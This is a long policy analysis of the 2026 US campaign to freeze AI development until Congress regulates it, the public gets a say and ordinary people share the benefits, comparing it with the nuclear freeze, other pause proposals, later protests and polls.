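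The nuclear freeze campaign is a less inspiring precedent for Irreplaceable, but perhaps a more useful one. The campaigners lost in the Senate and in the next presidential election, and the weapons they opposed arrived in Europe on schedule. In 1987 they got something better than a freeze, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy missiles they had already built. But that also required a negotiating partner in Moscow, whom American protesters could not choose.

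### If only the United States froze

Forsberg thought that asking both superpowers to stop was one of her proposal's strengths. The October demand, at least as Boston 25 News described it, was for a national freeze, which exposes it to the objection that China would carry on and take the lead.

AI companies had made the same argument about one another. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the people building AI increasingly agreed that progress might soon have to slow, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do.

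A federal law would solve this problem among American companies but not between countries. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies seem to have had this in mind when they signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier". The petition, quoted in Fortune, called for the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development.

A longer US freeze would give Chinese developers more time to catch up. If they are nine months behind and keep working at the same speed, they would still be three months behind after a six-month American freeze. Under the same assumptions, a freeze from the day of the walkout until January 1, 2030, when Irreplaceable hopes to have binding rules in place, would leave China more than two years ahead.

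That calculation doesn't account for how Chinese developers learn from American models and research, or for the American export controls that limit the chips they can buy. Without new American work to copy, they would probably slow down somewhat, but no one knows how much, and they might catch up anyway.

Sanders's reply, that an uncontrollable superintelligence would also harm the country that built it, works by changing what the winner gets. Let *G* be what a country gains by building superintelligence first, *L* what it loses if the system escapes control, and *p* the chance that it does. Building it is worthwhile only if:

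(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*

If the loss is 20 times as large as the gain, the country should refuse to build it whenever *p* is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Many of the people the walkout page quotes think the risk is higher. A government that puts the risk at 1% would keep racing. Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" suggests he is not very worried about losing control of it.

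Someone who accepts Sanders's argument may still doubt that the US would be wise to stop alone. If China builds an uncontrollable system anyway, Americans are no safer for having stayed out of the race. But as long as American companies are ahead, a US-only freeze would delay the date at which anyone reaches the dangerous level by up to the length of their lead. In the example above, that delay is at most nine months, which would help only if governments used the time to negotiate.

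It is unclear how Irreplaceable would answer the objection, beyond pointing out that experts called the nuclear freeze naive too. Other campaigners have been more direct. PauseAI wants a treaty, and Sanders wants Trump to talk to Xi Jinping.

Nuclear testing offers a precedent for one country stopping first, with mixed results. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed after about eighteen months. He announced another halt in October 1991, and this time Congress responded a year later with a nine-month moratorium on American tests. By then the Cold War was over, and it was fairly easy to tell from seismographs whether the other side had stopped.

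## The three conditions for lifting the freeze

The October 2026 protesters wanted AI development to stay frozen until Congress regulated AI, the public had a say over its use, and ordinary people shared in its economic benefits. They set no date for lifting the freeze, whereas Congress set a length of nine months when it halted American nuclear tests in 1992.

### How organisers and reporters worded the conditions

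Accounts of the demand differ on what would end the freeze. The MIT workshop invitation was the most explicit, describing a pause until there was a plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits. KQED described a pause to let the public and Congress set guardrails. Boston 25 News reported a call for a freeze and for "greater public participation in decisions" about how companies develop AI and how government regulates it. If the freeze is meant to give people time to write rules, it can end when they have written them, but if public participation is a separate demand, Congress could grant it in full without ending the freeze.

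Irreplaceable wrote on its walkout page that it was time "for the people to determine the future of AI, not big tech CEOs". That demand is about who should decide, and it would be hard to turn into a test for when to lift the freeze.

The conditions also differ from the platform on which Irreplaceable launched in August, which has three parts:

- **A say:** "Everyday Americans should decide how and where AI gets used", rather than companies.
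- **A stake:** The economy should work for everyone, not only for AI companies and their executives.
- **A slowdown:** Nobody should develop AI systems that pose existential risks to humans and the planet.

The demands for a public say and a share of the money became conditions for lifting the freeze. The demand for a slowdown is harder to place, but the freeze itself may be the slowdown. If so, companies could resume once those two conditions were met and there was a law, even if nobody had shown that the next generation of AI was controllable. The word "safety" in the MIT invitation would rule this out, but the usual summary of the three conditions would not.

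The other possibility is that the law Congress passes must itself forbid dangerous systems. Irreplaceable's own writing fits this reading better. Its published plan ends with "a legal wall" against developing AI that puts humans and the planet at risk, and the mission on its recruitment site makes preventing dangerous superintelligence a goal of federal policy. On this reading, a narrow permanent ban would replace the broad temporary freeze, and most AI development would restart. But a student who joined the walkout over jobs may not have known that the demands included a permanent ban.

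### The timetable to 2030

Irreplaceable has set out what it hopes to do each year:

- 2026: build a base of supporters from anger over data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and AI's effects on children
- 2027: bring workers, parents, teachers, nurses and faith leaders together with labour, consumer, child-safety and climate groups to develop "a shared federal agenda on AI"
- 2028: press every politician to endorse a say, a stake and a slowdown
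- 2029: push a new president and Congress to pass federal legislation within a hundred days
- 2030: have binding regulations in place by January 1

This timetable does not include the freeze, so any estimate of the freeze's length is an inference. A freeze that began on October 20, 2026 and ended on January 1, 2030 would last 38 months and 12 days. If passing a law were enough to lift it, without waiting for the detailed regulations, the freeze could end by late April 2029, after about 30 months.

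Both figures assume that the freeze started on the day of the walkout, which it did not. If the 2029 law also imposed the freeze, the freeze would last only the eight months or so between the law and the regulations. The same three conditions and timetable could therefore produce a freeze of about eight months or one of more than three years.

Eight months is also very little time to write the rules. A federal agency normally has to publish a draft, collect public comments, and answer them before a major regulation takes effect. That often takes more than a year, and companies that dislike the result can sue.

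If the coalition plans to decide in 2027 which law it wants, nobody at the October 2026 rallies could have known which law would end the freeze.

### What kind of law would count

Congress could regulate AI in ways that many of the protesters would oppose. The Trump administration has proposed a national framework that "would severely curtail states' ability to regulate AI", according to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions. If Congress enacted the framework, a company could argue that the condition had been met and resume training.

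Public Citizen, one of the walkout's partners, would disagree. Its December 2025 testimony to a House committee objected to three things that it said the industry's allies wanted from Congress: overriding state AI laws, weakening regulatory agencies, and giving developers broad immunity from lawsuits (Public Citizen, 2025). For this partner, at least, a law counts only if it leaves states free to pass stricter ones.

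Irreplaceable's own minimum is higher. It wants legislation that protects workers and families, defends freedoms and "draws a hard line against catastrophic risk". A federal law that only required chatbots to disclose that they are machines would regulate AI but do none of these things.

Some writers on the left doubted that the government should start with new legislation. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, asked why lawmakers should panic when the government could use existing laws. They also suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending investors' money so fast, rather than for safety. Agencies could begin enforcing existing laws at once. But consumer-protection and antitrust law mostly deal with deceptive claims and abuses of market power, and neither lets an official refuse permission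 for a training run. Even vigorous enforcement would not lift the freeze as the protesters worded it, because Congress would not have acted.

### Waiting for Congress to act twice

A compulsory national freeze would almost certainly need an act of Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress, and a president who halted private AI training by decree would face a similar legal challenge. So Congress would have to pass one law to start the freeze and another to end it.

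This looks circular. A Congress with enough votes to freeze the whole AI industry probably has enough votes to regulate it, and could do both in a single bill.

There are still good reasons to do it in two steps. A freeze is much quicker to draft than a system of licences, inspections and penalties. It also changes who gains from delay. Under the Senate's long-standing rules, 41 senators can block most bills. That now helps companies that want no federal rules, because development continues while Congress argues. During a freeze, the same deadlock would keep their training runs switched off, so the condition would give their lobbyists a strong reason to help Congress agree on something.

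The pressure could produce a bad law. Companies losing money every week would push for whatever bill could pass fastest, and members of Congress who wanted the freeze lifted would say it counted as regulation. This is another reason the law's minimum content matters.

In 1998 Congress imposed a similar moratorium, though on governments rather than companies. It barred states and cities from introducing new taxes on internet access for three years and created a commission to recommend a lasting policy. The commission could not reach the two-thirds majority it needed for formal recommendations on the main questions. Congress extended the moratorium repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. An AI freeze would have far more powerful opponents than the ban on internet taxes did, so it would be less likely to be extended for 18 years. The commission's failure is more relevant to an AI freeze than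 the extensions are, since people who agreed on a temporary halt could not agree on what should replace it.

The companies could remove the circularity by promising not to train new frontier models until Congress passed a law, much as Stop the AI Race wants them to promise to stop if their rivals do. But then the companies would also decide whether the law was good enough.

### Four ways to give the public a say

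The protesters presumably wanted this condition to require more than a vote in Congress, where voters already have a say through their representatives. Every law passes by such a vote, so if that were enough, the condition would add nothing to the one about regulation.

The *AI Accountability Agenda*, a set of proposals for Congress from the office of Massachusetts senator Ed Markey, cites surveys in which 71% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 57% of voters believed its risks outweighed its benefits. These results are useful for persuading politicians, but people who answer a pollster haven't decided anything, and a regulator can't tell from either result which uses of AI to allow.

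**Local consent to data centres** gives people a real decision to make. Waging Nonviolence (2026), a publication about protest movements, valued the projects that local campaigns stopped or delayed in 2025 at $156 billion. Residents often have practical reasons to object, such as water use. According to the same article, a mid-sized AI data centre uses about as much water as a small town, and larger ones use about 5 million gallons a day, as much as a city of 50,000 people.

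The $156 billion figure combines cancelled projects with delayed ones, and a company that one county turns away may build in the next. Like Sanders's data-centre bill, local consent covers the building but not what the company does inside it. A rural county of 20,000 people could veto a site that a company needs, while 8 million New Yorkers would have no vote on the models run at such sites.

**Worker bargaining** comes closer to what the platform calls deciding "how and where AI gets used". A union can negotiate over whether an employer may introduce a system, who checks its output, and what happens to the staff it replaces. But these agreements can be hard to enforce. According to *National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI takeover* (2026), Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 veteran nurses and replaced them with AI software, months after they won a contract with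 explicit protections against automation. Shaiju Kalathil, a nurse on the union's executive committee there, called the layoffs "a violation of the contract that we recently won by going on strike".

If the union's account is right, these nurses had about as strong a say as American workers ever get, but they still lost their jobs. Most American employees have much less say, since only about one in ten belongs to a union.

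Unions don't all want the same thing, either. *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (Axios, 2026) reported that in April, leaders of many of the largest unions joined Senator Sanders to call for an equitable rollout with workers in control. That is not necessarily a call to stop development. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) described union leaders who embrace AI and face resistance from their own members. If such a leader signed an agreement with an AI company, the members might reasonably deny that they had a say.

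**Citizens' assemblies** are meant to show what ordinary people would choose if they had time to study a question. Organisers draw names by lot and adjust the draw so the members roughly match the population in age, region and income. Members hear from experts and campaigners over several weekends, discuss the evidence in small groups, and vote on recommendations. Pull the Plug, the British group that marched with PauseAI in February, wants the UK government to fund such assemblies on AI and carry out whatever they decide. If the government refuses, the group plans to set up an assembly itself.

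A citizens' assembly whose recommendations are not binding may achieve little. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country remove its constitutional ban on abortion, and voters did so the following year. In France, 150 citizens drew up climate proposals that President Macron had promised to pass on "without filter", but the government and Parliament weakened or dropped many of them. The Irish assembly had more effect partly because a referendum followed. The United States has no national referendum, so Congress would almost certainly have to vote on an American assembly's recommendations before they became law.

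Small assemblies are also a poor way to measure public opinion. With 100 members drawn at random, the margin of error on an evenly divided question is about 10 percentage points, so a 55–45 vote would be weak evidence of which side the country favoured. The case for an assembly is that its members have learned something about the subject, but people who didn't take part may not feel consulted.

The nuclear freeze campaign also used ballot questions, which together made up the largest single-issue referendum in US history up to then, according to Lovely. Similar local votes on AI would be possible, because some states and many cities let residents put advisory questions on the ballot. These votes would give the public a direct say, although a vote for a freeze in 2028 wouldn't settle how AI companies should behave in 2035.

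None of these methods has an obvious judge. Congress could declare that the public had had its say, but it is one of the bodies the public is supposed to influence. If Irreplaceable decided, a private organisation a few months old would hold a veto over an industry. An act of Congress could avoid the problem by naming a specific event, such as the publication of an assembly's report, but the condition could then be met without people feeling heard.

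### Ways to share the benefits

Sanders and the union leaders had already linked a pause to economic security in April. Futurism's *Injury to One* described their demand as a pause on AI development until displaced workers had ample safety nets. Proposals for sharing the gains of AI fall into four broad types.

| Mechanism | How people would benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend | Everyone receives an equal regular payment | People who lose their jobs get no more than anyone else |
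| Public ownership | The government holds shares in AI companies on the public's behalf | The shares pay little if the companies make no profit |
| Tax on AI companies | The revenue pays for unemployment benefits, retraining or public services | Companies can raise prices or move their profits abroad |
| Worker protections | Employers face limits on replacing staff or must bargain first | Young people whom nobody has hired yet get no protection |

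A government can combine them, as Sanders's proposed sovereign wealth fund would combine a tax with public ownership. Suppose that the fund kept the $7 trillion value his office gave it, paid out 4% a year, and divided the money equally among 340 million Americans:

$7 trillion × 0.04 = $280 billion a year

$280 billion ÷ 340 million people ≈ $820 each

That would be welcome, but it would replace less than 2% of the pay of somebody who had lost a $60,000 job. If the fund instead paid only people whose jobs AI had eliminated, and there were 5 million of them, each would receive $56,000 a year, which would nearly replace that salary.

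The second option requires an official to decide who lost a job to AI. Employers have many reasons for cutting staff and may not know which one mattered most. A graduate who never gets a first interview can't prove that AI was the reason. An equal dividend avoids these disputes, but it leaves most of the cost of automation with the people who lose their jobs.

Both calculations also depend on share prices. AI companies spend heavily on chips and data centres and may pay no dividends for years, so the fund might have to sell shares to make its payments. A freeze could lower share prices. If it halved them, the equal payment would fall to about $410.

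Companies have begun to share some money voluntarily. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft are funding RAISE US, a nonprofit that retrains workers and is led by Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary. The Next Web's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon are funding RAISE US* (2026) reported that RAISE US had raised more than $500 million. At $10,000 a person, that would retrain 50,000 people out of a labour force of about 170 million. Raimondo told Fortune (2026) that the nonprofit wanted states to test ideas that Congress could later adopt, so its experiments may matter more than the size of its budget.

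It is also uncertain what people should retrain for. Vivienne Ming, a neuroscientist quoted in the same article, accepted that wealth from AI might create enough demand for workers to offset the losses. But she thought the skills that would matter included not only trades such as plumbing and construction but also curiosity and intellectual flexibility, which neither schools nor labour policy was developing.

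The nonprofit that controls OpenAI also announced $40.5 million in grants in December 2025, Fortune (2026) reported, for community organisations to support AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity. This is about 12 cents per person in the US. An advisory board that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta had recommended that OpenAI give its nonprofit far more resources and consult communities widely about how AI affected them. Gifts like these can do some good, but the companies choose the amounts and can stop giving, so it is hard to see them as the "stake" that Irreplaceable's supporters want.

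Worker protections cost the government less and often apply to one occupation at a time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the Teamsters union backed a Massachusetts bill to require a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles, which would in effect keep a person employed in each one. It also reported that Oregon's legislature passed a bill forbidding AI to use the title "nurse". The bill protects patients from being misled, but a hospital could still replace nurses with software that used a different title.

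### When would the benefits be shared?

Congress could meet the condition on benefits by passing a law that created a fund or a tax, and the date it was met would be clear. But the law might deliver very little, and companies would have resumed training by the time people found out.

Waiting for results would be more faithful to the demand but could take years. *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), from Senator Sanders's office, includes a chart that could be used to measure them. It compares wage growth since 1973 with growth in productivity and corporate profits. A strict test might require pay to keep up with productivity for, say, five years in a row. But wages also depend on interest rates, immigration, trade and much else, so a recession could prolong the freeze even if AI companies had shared their profits generously.

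Timing is also a problem, because the largest economic gains that AI companies promise would come from models they have not yet built. During a freeze on training, people could share the profits from existing models, but they would have only a promise of a share in the gains from future ones.

Benefits can shrink after they begin. Alaska's oil-funded investment fund, the best-known American model for an AI dividend, has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. State politicians set the amount each year, and it fell from $1,702 in 2024 to $1,000 in 2025. If a future Congress cut an AI dividend in the same way, people would have a smaller share than when the freeze ended. The protesters' conditions don't settle whether the freeze should then return.

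The condition can also expand to cover most of domestic policy. A coalition statement published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls for an AI plan that delivers shared prosperity. Its list of what Americans need includes good and stable jobs, functioning public institutions, safe online spaces for children, and clean, affordable energy. Many voters would like all of these, but few would expect any government to finish providing them by 2030.

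### Are the conditions too vague to end a freeze?

A critic could reasonably say that a freeze on these terms would be unworkable. A company would not know what it had to do to resume work, investors would not know how long to wait, and a court would have no standard to apply. Campaigners who wanted the freeze to continue could always argue that the public had too little say or too small a share. An open-ended freeze might then become permanent without anyone having voted for that.

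The usual answer is that a movement sets goals and legislators write the terms. The nuclear freeze partly supports this. According to Lovely's summary, Maar argues that the freeze's easily understood idea opened up a debate long dominated by people with technical degrees. A demand that included a staffing schedule for a federal department would have kept most people away. The October protesters could also point out that they were asking politicians to act, and that politicians have lawyers to draft the terms.

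Large movements can make specific demands. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington published ten, including a national minimum wage, for which they suggested two dollars an hour. The Freeze AI Now conditions could be made similarly specific in a short document. The versions of the three conditions below are invented, but each includes an event that an official could check.

| Condition | A version that someone could check | What it would leave out |
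|---|---|---|
| Congress regulates AI | A licensing law for frontier training is in force | Most uses of existing products |
| The public has a say | A citizens' assembly reports, and Congress votes on its proposals within 90 days | Any guarantee that Congress accepts them |
| People share the benefits | The Treasury makes its first payments from a public AI fund | Workers who lose more than they receive |

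Every entry in the right-hand column would disappoint somebody in the coalition. Some partners want things that none of the three conditions include. Humans in Control, which joined the walkout, describes its ultimate goal as a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. Even if Congress passed a strong domestic law, consulted the public and paid everyone a dividend, the group would still have most of its work left to do. The freeze could also end before any of the companies had made the promise that Stop the AI Race wanted.

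The vagueness, like that of the word "freeze", helps hold the coalition together, and other campaigns have used the same method. A statement against Anthropic attracted both supporters of faster AI development and people who fear it, which *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) attributes partly to wording so vague that almost anyone could sign.

If the movement leaves the terms to legislators, they may drop some of its conditions. Sanders, one of its closest allies in Congress, has already done so. He included local consent and shared wealth as conditions in his data-centre bill but not in his later bill with Casar. Legislators less sympathetic to the movement would probably drop more of its conditions.

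This may not matter much for a first day of protest, because the organisers mainly needed people to turn up. It will matter more in 2028, when Irreplaceable plans to ask every politician to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown". A candidate could agree to all three, then vote for a law that overrides the states, requires a few public hearings and pays for some retraining. Unless the coalition has agreed on its terms by then, it will have trouble showing that the candidate broke a promise.

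## Since October 20: responses from Congress, companies and other campaigners

By early December 2026, no freeze had begun. In the six weeks after the walkout, campaigners held more marches, prominent scientists signed a statement against Anthropic, and employees at two leading companies told a reporter that they feared their companies' models. There is no good evidence that the walkout caused any of this, and most of the people involved wanted something other than a freeze with three conditions.

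### Congress before and after the midterms

The House of Representatives was in recess when the protesters called on Congress to regulate AI. In September, 107 House Democrats, about half of the party's House members, had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards, as Stan reported in *Action, not vacation* (2026). Some of them wanted the House to stay until it had passed such safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). McDaniel reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (2026) that the House instead went home early and was not due back until after the November elections.

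The Democrats made their request a month before the walkout, so it can't have been a response to the protest. There is no clear sign that anyone in Congress replied to the protesters afterwards. The recess did help the protesters in one way, because members were campaigning in their home districts, where constituents could reach them more easily.

It also used up much of the time left for the bill by Sanders and Casar to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. They released the text on September 23, just over 14 weeks before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the House was away for at least the first six. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by January 3 dies. Cappelletti said on the day of the bill's release that it was unlikely to pass, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce it again. The same deadline applies to Sanders's data-centre bill.

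The November midterms could not change this by December, because the winners don't take their seats until January. A new majority in either chamber can hold hearings and decide which bills come to a vote. But Donald Trump remains president until January 2029, and overriding his veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Unless he changes his mind, a compulsory freeze is very unlikely before 2029, when Irreplaceable already plans to push for legislation.

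The elections were also a poor test of support for a freeze. In the nuclear freeze campaign, people voted on the proposal itself. Votes for members of Congress in 2026 were much more likely to be about prices, immigration or the president than about AI. The walkout probably drew a few thousand people nationwide, and there is no evidence that it affected any race.

### A $46 billion plan for displaced workers

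The most detailed new proposal on AI and jobs came from outside Congress. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, and Jacob Leibenluft, who served in the Obama and Biden administrations, published a 70-page report on preparing workers for layoffs caused by AI. Stoll (2026), in *Democrats Eye $46 Billion Welfare Spending Blowout to Combat AI ‘Dislocation’*, called it a plan by "the Democrats". It is a policy paper, not a bill, though Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona was due to appear with Sperling at an event about it on December 2.

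Among other things, the two propose:

- two years of extended unemployment benefits
- a new emergency power for the secretary of labor
- $15 billion for states to spend on services such as individual career planning
- a $20 billion fund, spread over five years, to help companies avoid layoffs

The fund could support work-sharing. A company that needs 20% less labour because of AI could cut everyone's week from 40 hours to 32 and keep paying for 40, instead of dismissing a fifth of its staff. Suppose that it has 100 workers, each paid $60,000 a year. Keeping them all would cost $1.2 million a year more than dismissing 20 of them, or $12,000 for each of the 100. If the fund paid half of that, and spent its whole budget on work-sharing, it could support:

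$4 billion a year ÷ $6,000 per worker ≈ 667,000 workers

That would prevent about 133,000 layoffs at any one time, which would help a great deal in a mild disruption but very little if AI displaced millions of people.

Stoll objects that Sperling and Leibenluft draw on their experience with the $1.9 trillion American Rescue Plan of 2021, which he blames for inflation. The comparison is weak because the new plan would cost less than 3% as much.

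Sperling and Leibenluft want governments to act now, before they know how many jobs AI will eliminate. Campaigners make a similar argument for a pause, but Sperling and Leibenluft want to prepare for AI rather than stop it. Their fund would help companies "as they adapt to increased AI usage". It would protect some workers from losses but would not give the public a share in AI companies' profits, so it would meet only part of the protesters' demand for shared benefits. Their paper is 70 pages long, so they probably did not write it in response to a protest held a few weeks earlier.

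### The November 14 marches and the summit in Shenzhen

It is unclear whether the White House replied to the walkout. Cappelletti reported that Trump had resisted calls for more oversight of AI that September, putting him at odds with Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. The next marches targeted Trump directly because he was about to meet Xi Jinping at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen.

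On Saturday, November 14, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, according to Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026), a Greek report that drew on the news agency AFP. They wanted the United States and China to negotiate a treaty banning the development of superintelligence. Michael Trazzi of Stop the AI Race, which organised the protest, told them he feared that companies in the two countries would soon build an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone there.

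The organisers planned marches in New York, Washington and Paris for the same day. Their call for the Paris march, *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA* (L'Agenda Militant Indépendant), asked Trump and Xi to agree to end the AI arms race. The route ran from the American embassy to the Chinese one and finished at the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Pause IA, the French chapter of PauseAI, also called on people to march. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) described the demand as an international treaty.

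Stop the AI Race had already appealed to chief executives and to San Francisco's city government that year. The main problem with the promises it sought from companies was that if one company refused, none of the others would be bound. A treaty would solve this. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer who attended the San Francisco protest, said that if only Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI would take the lead, and if only the United States slowed down, China would.

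That is a good argument for a treaty, but it is also an argument against the national freeze that Boston 25 News described in October. Irreplaceable lists Stop the AI Race as a partner in the October walkout, so Stop the AI Race supported both demands within four weeks. The two demands are compatible if an American freeze is a first step towards a treaty. But the treaty described in San Francisco would ban only superintelligence, whereas a freeze might stop the training of every new frontier model. As reported, the treaty demand also did not call for a public say or for sharing the benefits.

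The San Francisco crowd was about six times as large as the one KQED counted outside OpenAI on October 20. Stop the AI Race had already brought out hundreds of people in July, before Irreplaceable had a public presence, so the walkout may not explain the growth.

The summit brought no visible progress towards a treaty. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration with four points: reducing nuclear risks, refining more oil, reforming the United Nations and limiting the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court, according to Democracy Now!'s *Trump Blasts ICC, Praises Presidents Xi and Putin at Unprecedented Trilateral Summit* (2026). Trump and Xi might still have discussed AI privately, and five days after a march is normally too soon for governments to agree on an arms treaty. But the declaration included no promise about AI, even though its point about nuclear risks suggests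 that the three leaders were willing to make at least a general promise about a dangerous technology.

### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". It also says the company weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that served its own interests.

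The Center for AI Safety's part in this is slightly unclear. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), said it had "joined" the coalition. Six days later, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of its newsletter, said that the Center had led the statement and that more than 1,000 people had signed it.

The signatories ask only that "we" reject Anthropic's attempt to amass power. They don't specify whether that means refusing to buy its shares, work there or use its products. They don't call for a pause, law or treaty, and they don't mention giving the public a say or sharing the benefits. The October protesters also worried about concentrated power, but they wanted ordinary people to have some of that power, while the signatories don't say who should have it.

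This helps to explain how Nate Soares and Guillaume Verdon could both sign. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt. Verdon is a leader of a movement to develop technology as fast as possible. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) listed him under his online name, Beff Jezos. The two could agree that Anthropic's reputation for safety was undeserved while disagreeing completely about a freeze.

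A campaign against one company also has the problem Davis described. If customers and investors left Anthropic for its rivals, the same kind of research would continue elsewhere. The signatories reply that Anthropic is a special case because it uses its safety reputation to win support that its rivals don't get. That is a reason to correct the reputation, but doing so wouldn't slow the industry as a whole.

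Anthropic began selling shares to the public the next day. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that it raised more than $81 billion, a record, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. No one can know whether it would have raised more without the statement. The sale also gave many more people a financial reason to oppose a freeze, which would probably lower the price of their shares. Sanders's proposed wealth fund would give the public half of each of the largest AI companies. Half of Anthropic would be worth $750 billion at that valuation, or about $2,200 for each American.

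### Fears inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On November 24, Madison Mills reported in Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). Mills cited more than two dozen sources, who thought AI was becoming more powerful much faster than people were learning to control it. The two companies employ thousands of people, so the sources can't show how common this fear is. But the sources were in a better position than the protesters to know what the unreleased models could do.

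The staff were debating three options, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*, summarised the report:

- keep future frontier models for the company's own use
- sell narrower products and limit outsiders' access to them
- stop training more powerful models

Only the third option resembles a freeze on training. Under the first, a company could keep building stronger models, and outsiders would know less about them. It could also use its best model to improve its products or research while selling customers a weaker one, which would make it harder to share the benefits widely. Under all three options, the companies would make the decision and the public would have no say.

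OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic told Axios that it might slow down or hold back, and pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This point supports the campaigners who want to stop training rather than releases.

The companies made these statements in answer to questions about their own employees. It is unclear whether either company replied directly to the October protesters, and neither promised to wait for a law, public consent or shared benefits. Because the companies had already talked about slower development in September, before the walkout, their willingness to slow down in November is not evidence that the protesters persuaded them.

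### Later protests by PauseAI and Extinction Rebellion

PauseAI held a rally on November 21 to demand a moratorium on advanced AI. About 1,000 people attended, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Jordan Mills, 2026), a short article on a small news site. If that is right, the rally was more than three times as large as PauseAI's February march in London.

On December 5, the climate group Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds of people through central London behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. They wanted urgent regulation of AI and a halt to the expansion of large data centres. Climate activists marched with people worried about AI products already in use, a mix closer to that of the American walkout than at any other protest after October 20.

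### What opinion polls can show

Polls show different levels of public support for these demands depending on the question asked. For a poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely US voters on February 19 and 20, 2026. More than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI, rejected careless development and wanted companies held accountable for harm.

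The margin of error for a sample of that size is about three percentage points, so chance can't explain such large majorities, though the wording might. The institute showed people pairs of opposing statements and asked which they preferred. This avoids the common problem that some people agree with almost any statement they read, but it makes the result depend on how attractive the opposing statement is. To take two invented pairs, most people would choose "humans should stay in charge of AI" over "companies should develop AI without limits", while fewer would probably choose it over "the United States should stay ahead of China in AI".

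In the institute's October 2025 poll, majorities supported both robust regulation and holding back superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe, though regulation was more popular. Neither result shows that most respondents wanted to stop every frontier training run.

Wording also affected support for a pause in polls taken after the 2023 open letter. YouGov found that 58% to 61% of Americans supported one, depending on the question. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used more neutral wording that April and found 51% in favour and 25% against. These results suggest that wording alone can change support by up to ten points, though they are more than three years old and AI has changed a great deal since then.

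Answers to a question about sharing the gains would depend at least as much on its wording. A pollster could describe Sanders's wealth fund as "a public fund that gives every American a share in AI" or as "a government takeover of half of the largest AI companies", and would get very different answers.

The protesters' full demand is even harder to test, because it combines a freeze with three conditions for ending it. Suppose that 70% of people support each of the three conditions when a pollster asks about them separately. If the same people support all three, support for the whole set is also 70%. If the supporters overlap as little as possible, it is only 10%:

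100% − (3 × 30%) = 10%

Separate polls on regulation, public control and shared benefits therefore can't establish how many people would support a freeze on those terms.

The February poll was also taken eight months before the walkout, so it cannot measure whether the walkout changed anyone's mind. A pollster would have to ask the same question shortly before and shortly after October 20. Even then, the Axios report or the row over Anthropic might have caused any increase in support by late November.

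## The demands compared term by term

The table below compares the March 2023 letter, PauseAI's proposal, the October 2025 statement on superintelligence and the October 2026 freeze on the six questions. "Not stated" means that the text of a call does not answer the question, and "Unclear" means that Irreplaceable's statements and the news reports do not settle it.

| | 2023 letter | PauseAI's proposal | 2025 statement | October 2026 freeze |
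|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops? | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Training of the most powerful general AI systems | Development of superintelligence | "AI development"; *unclear* whether this means training, products or data centres |
| Whom does it bind? | All AI labs | Developers everywhere, through a treaty | *Not stated* | *Unclear*; probably companies in the United States |
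| Who enforces it? | The labs themselves, or governments if the labs are slow; means of checking *not stated* | A new international agency | *Not stated* | *Unclear* |
| How long does it last? | At least six months | No fixed term | No fixed term | No fixed term |
| What ends it? | *Not stated*; either the calendar or shared safety protocols | Knowing how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in | Congress regulates AI, the public has a say, and ordinary people share the benefits |
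| What are the reasons? | Loss of control, propaganda, jobs, decisions by unelected tech leaders | Mainly human extinction | From economic obsolescence to extinction | Jobs, climate, privacy, democracy and extinction |

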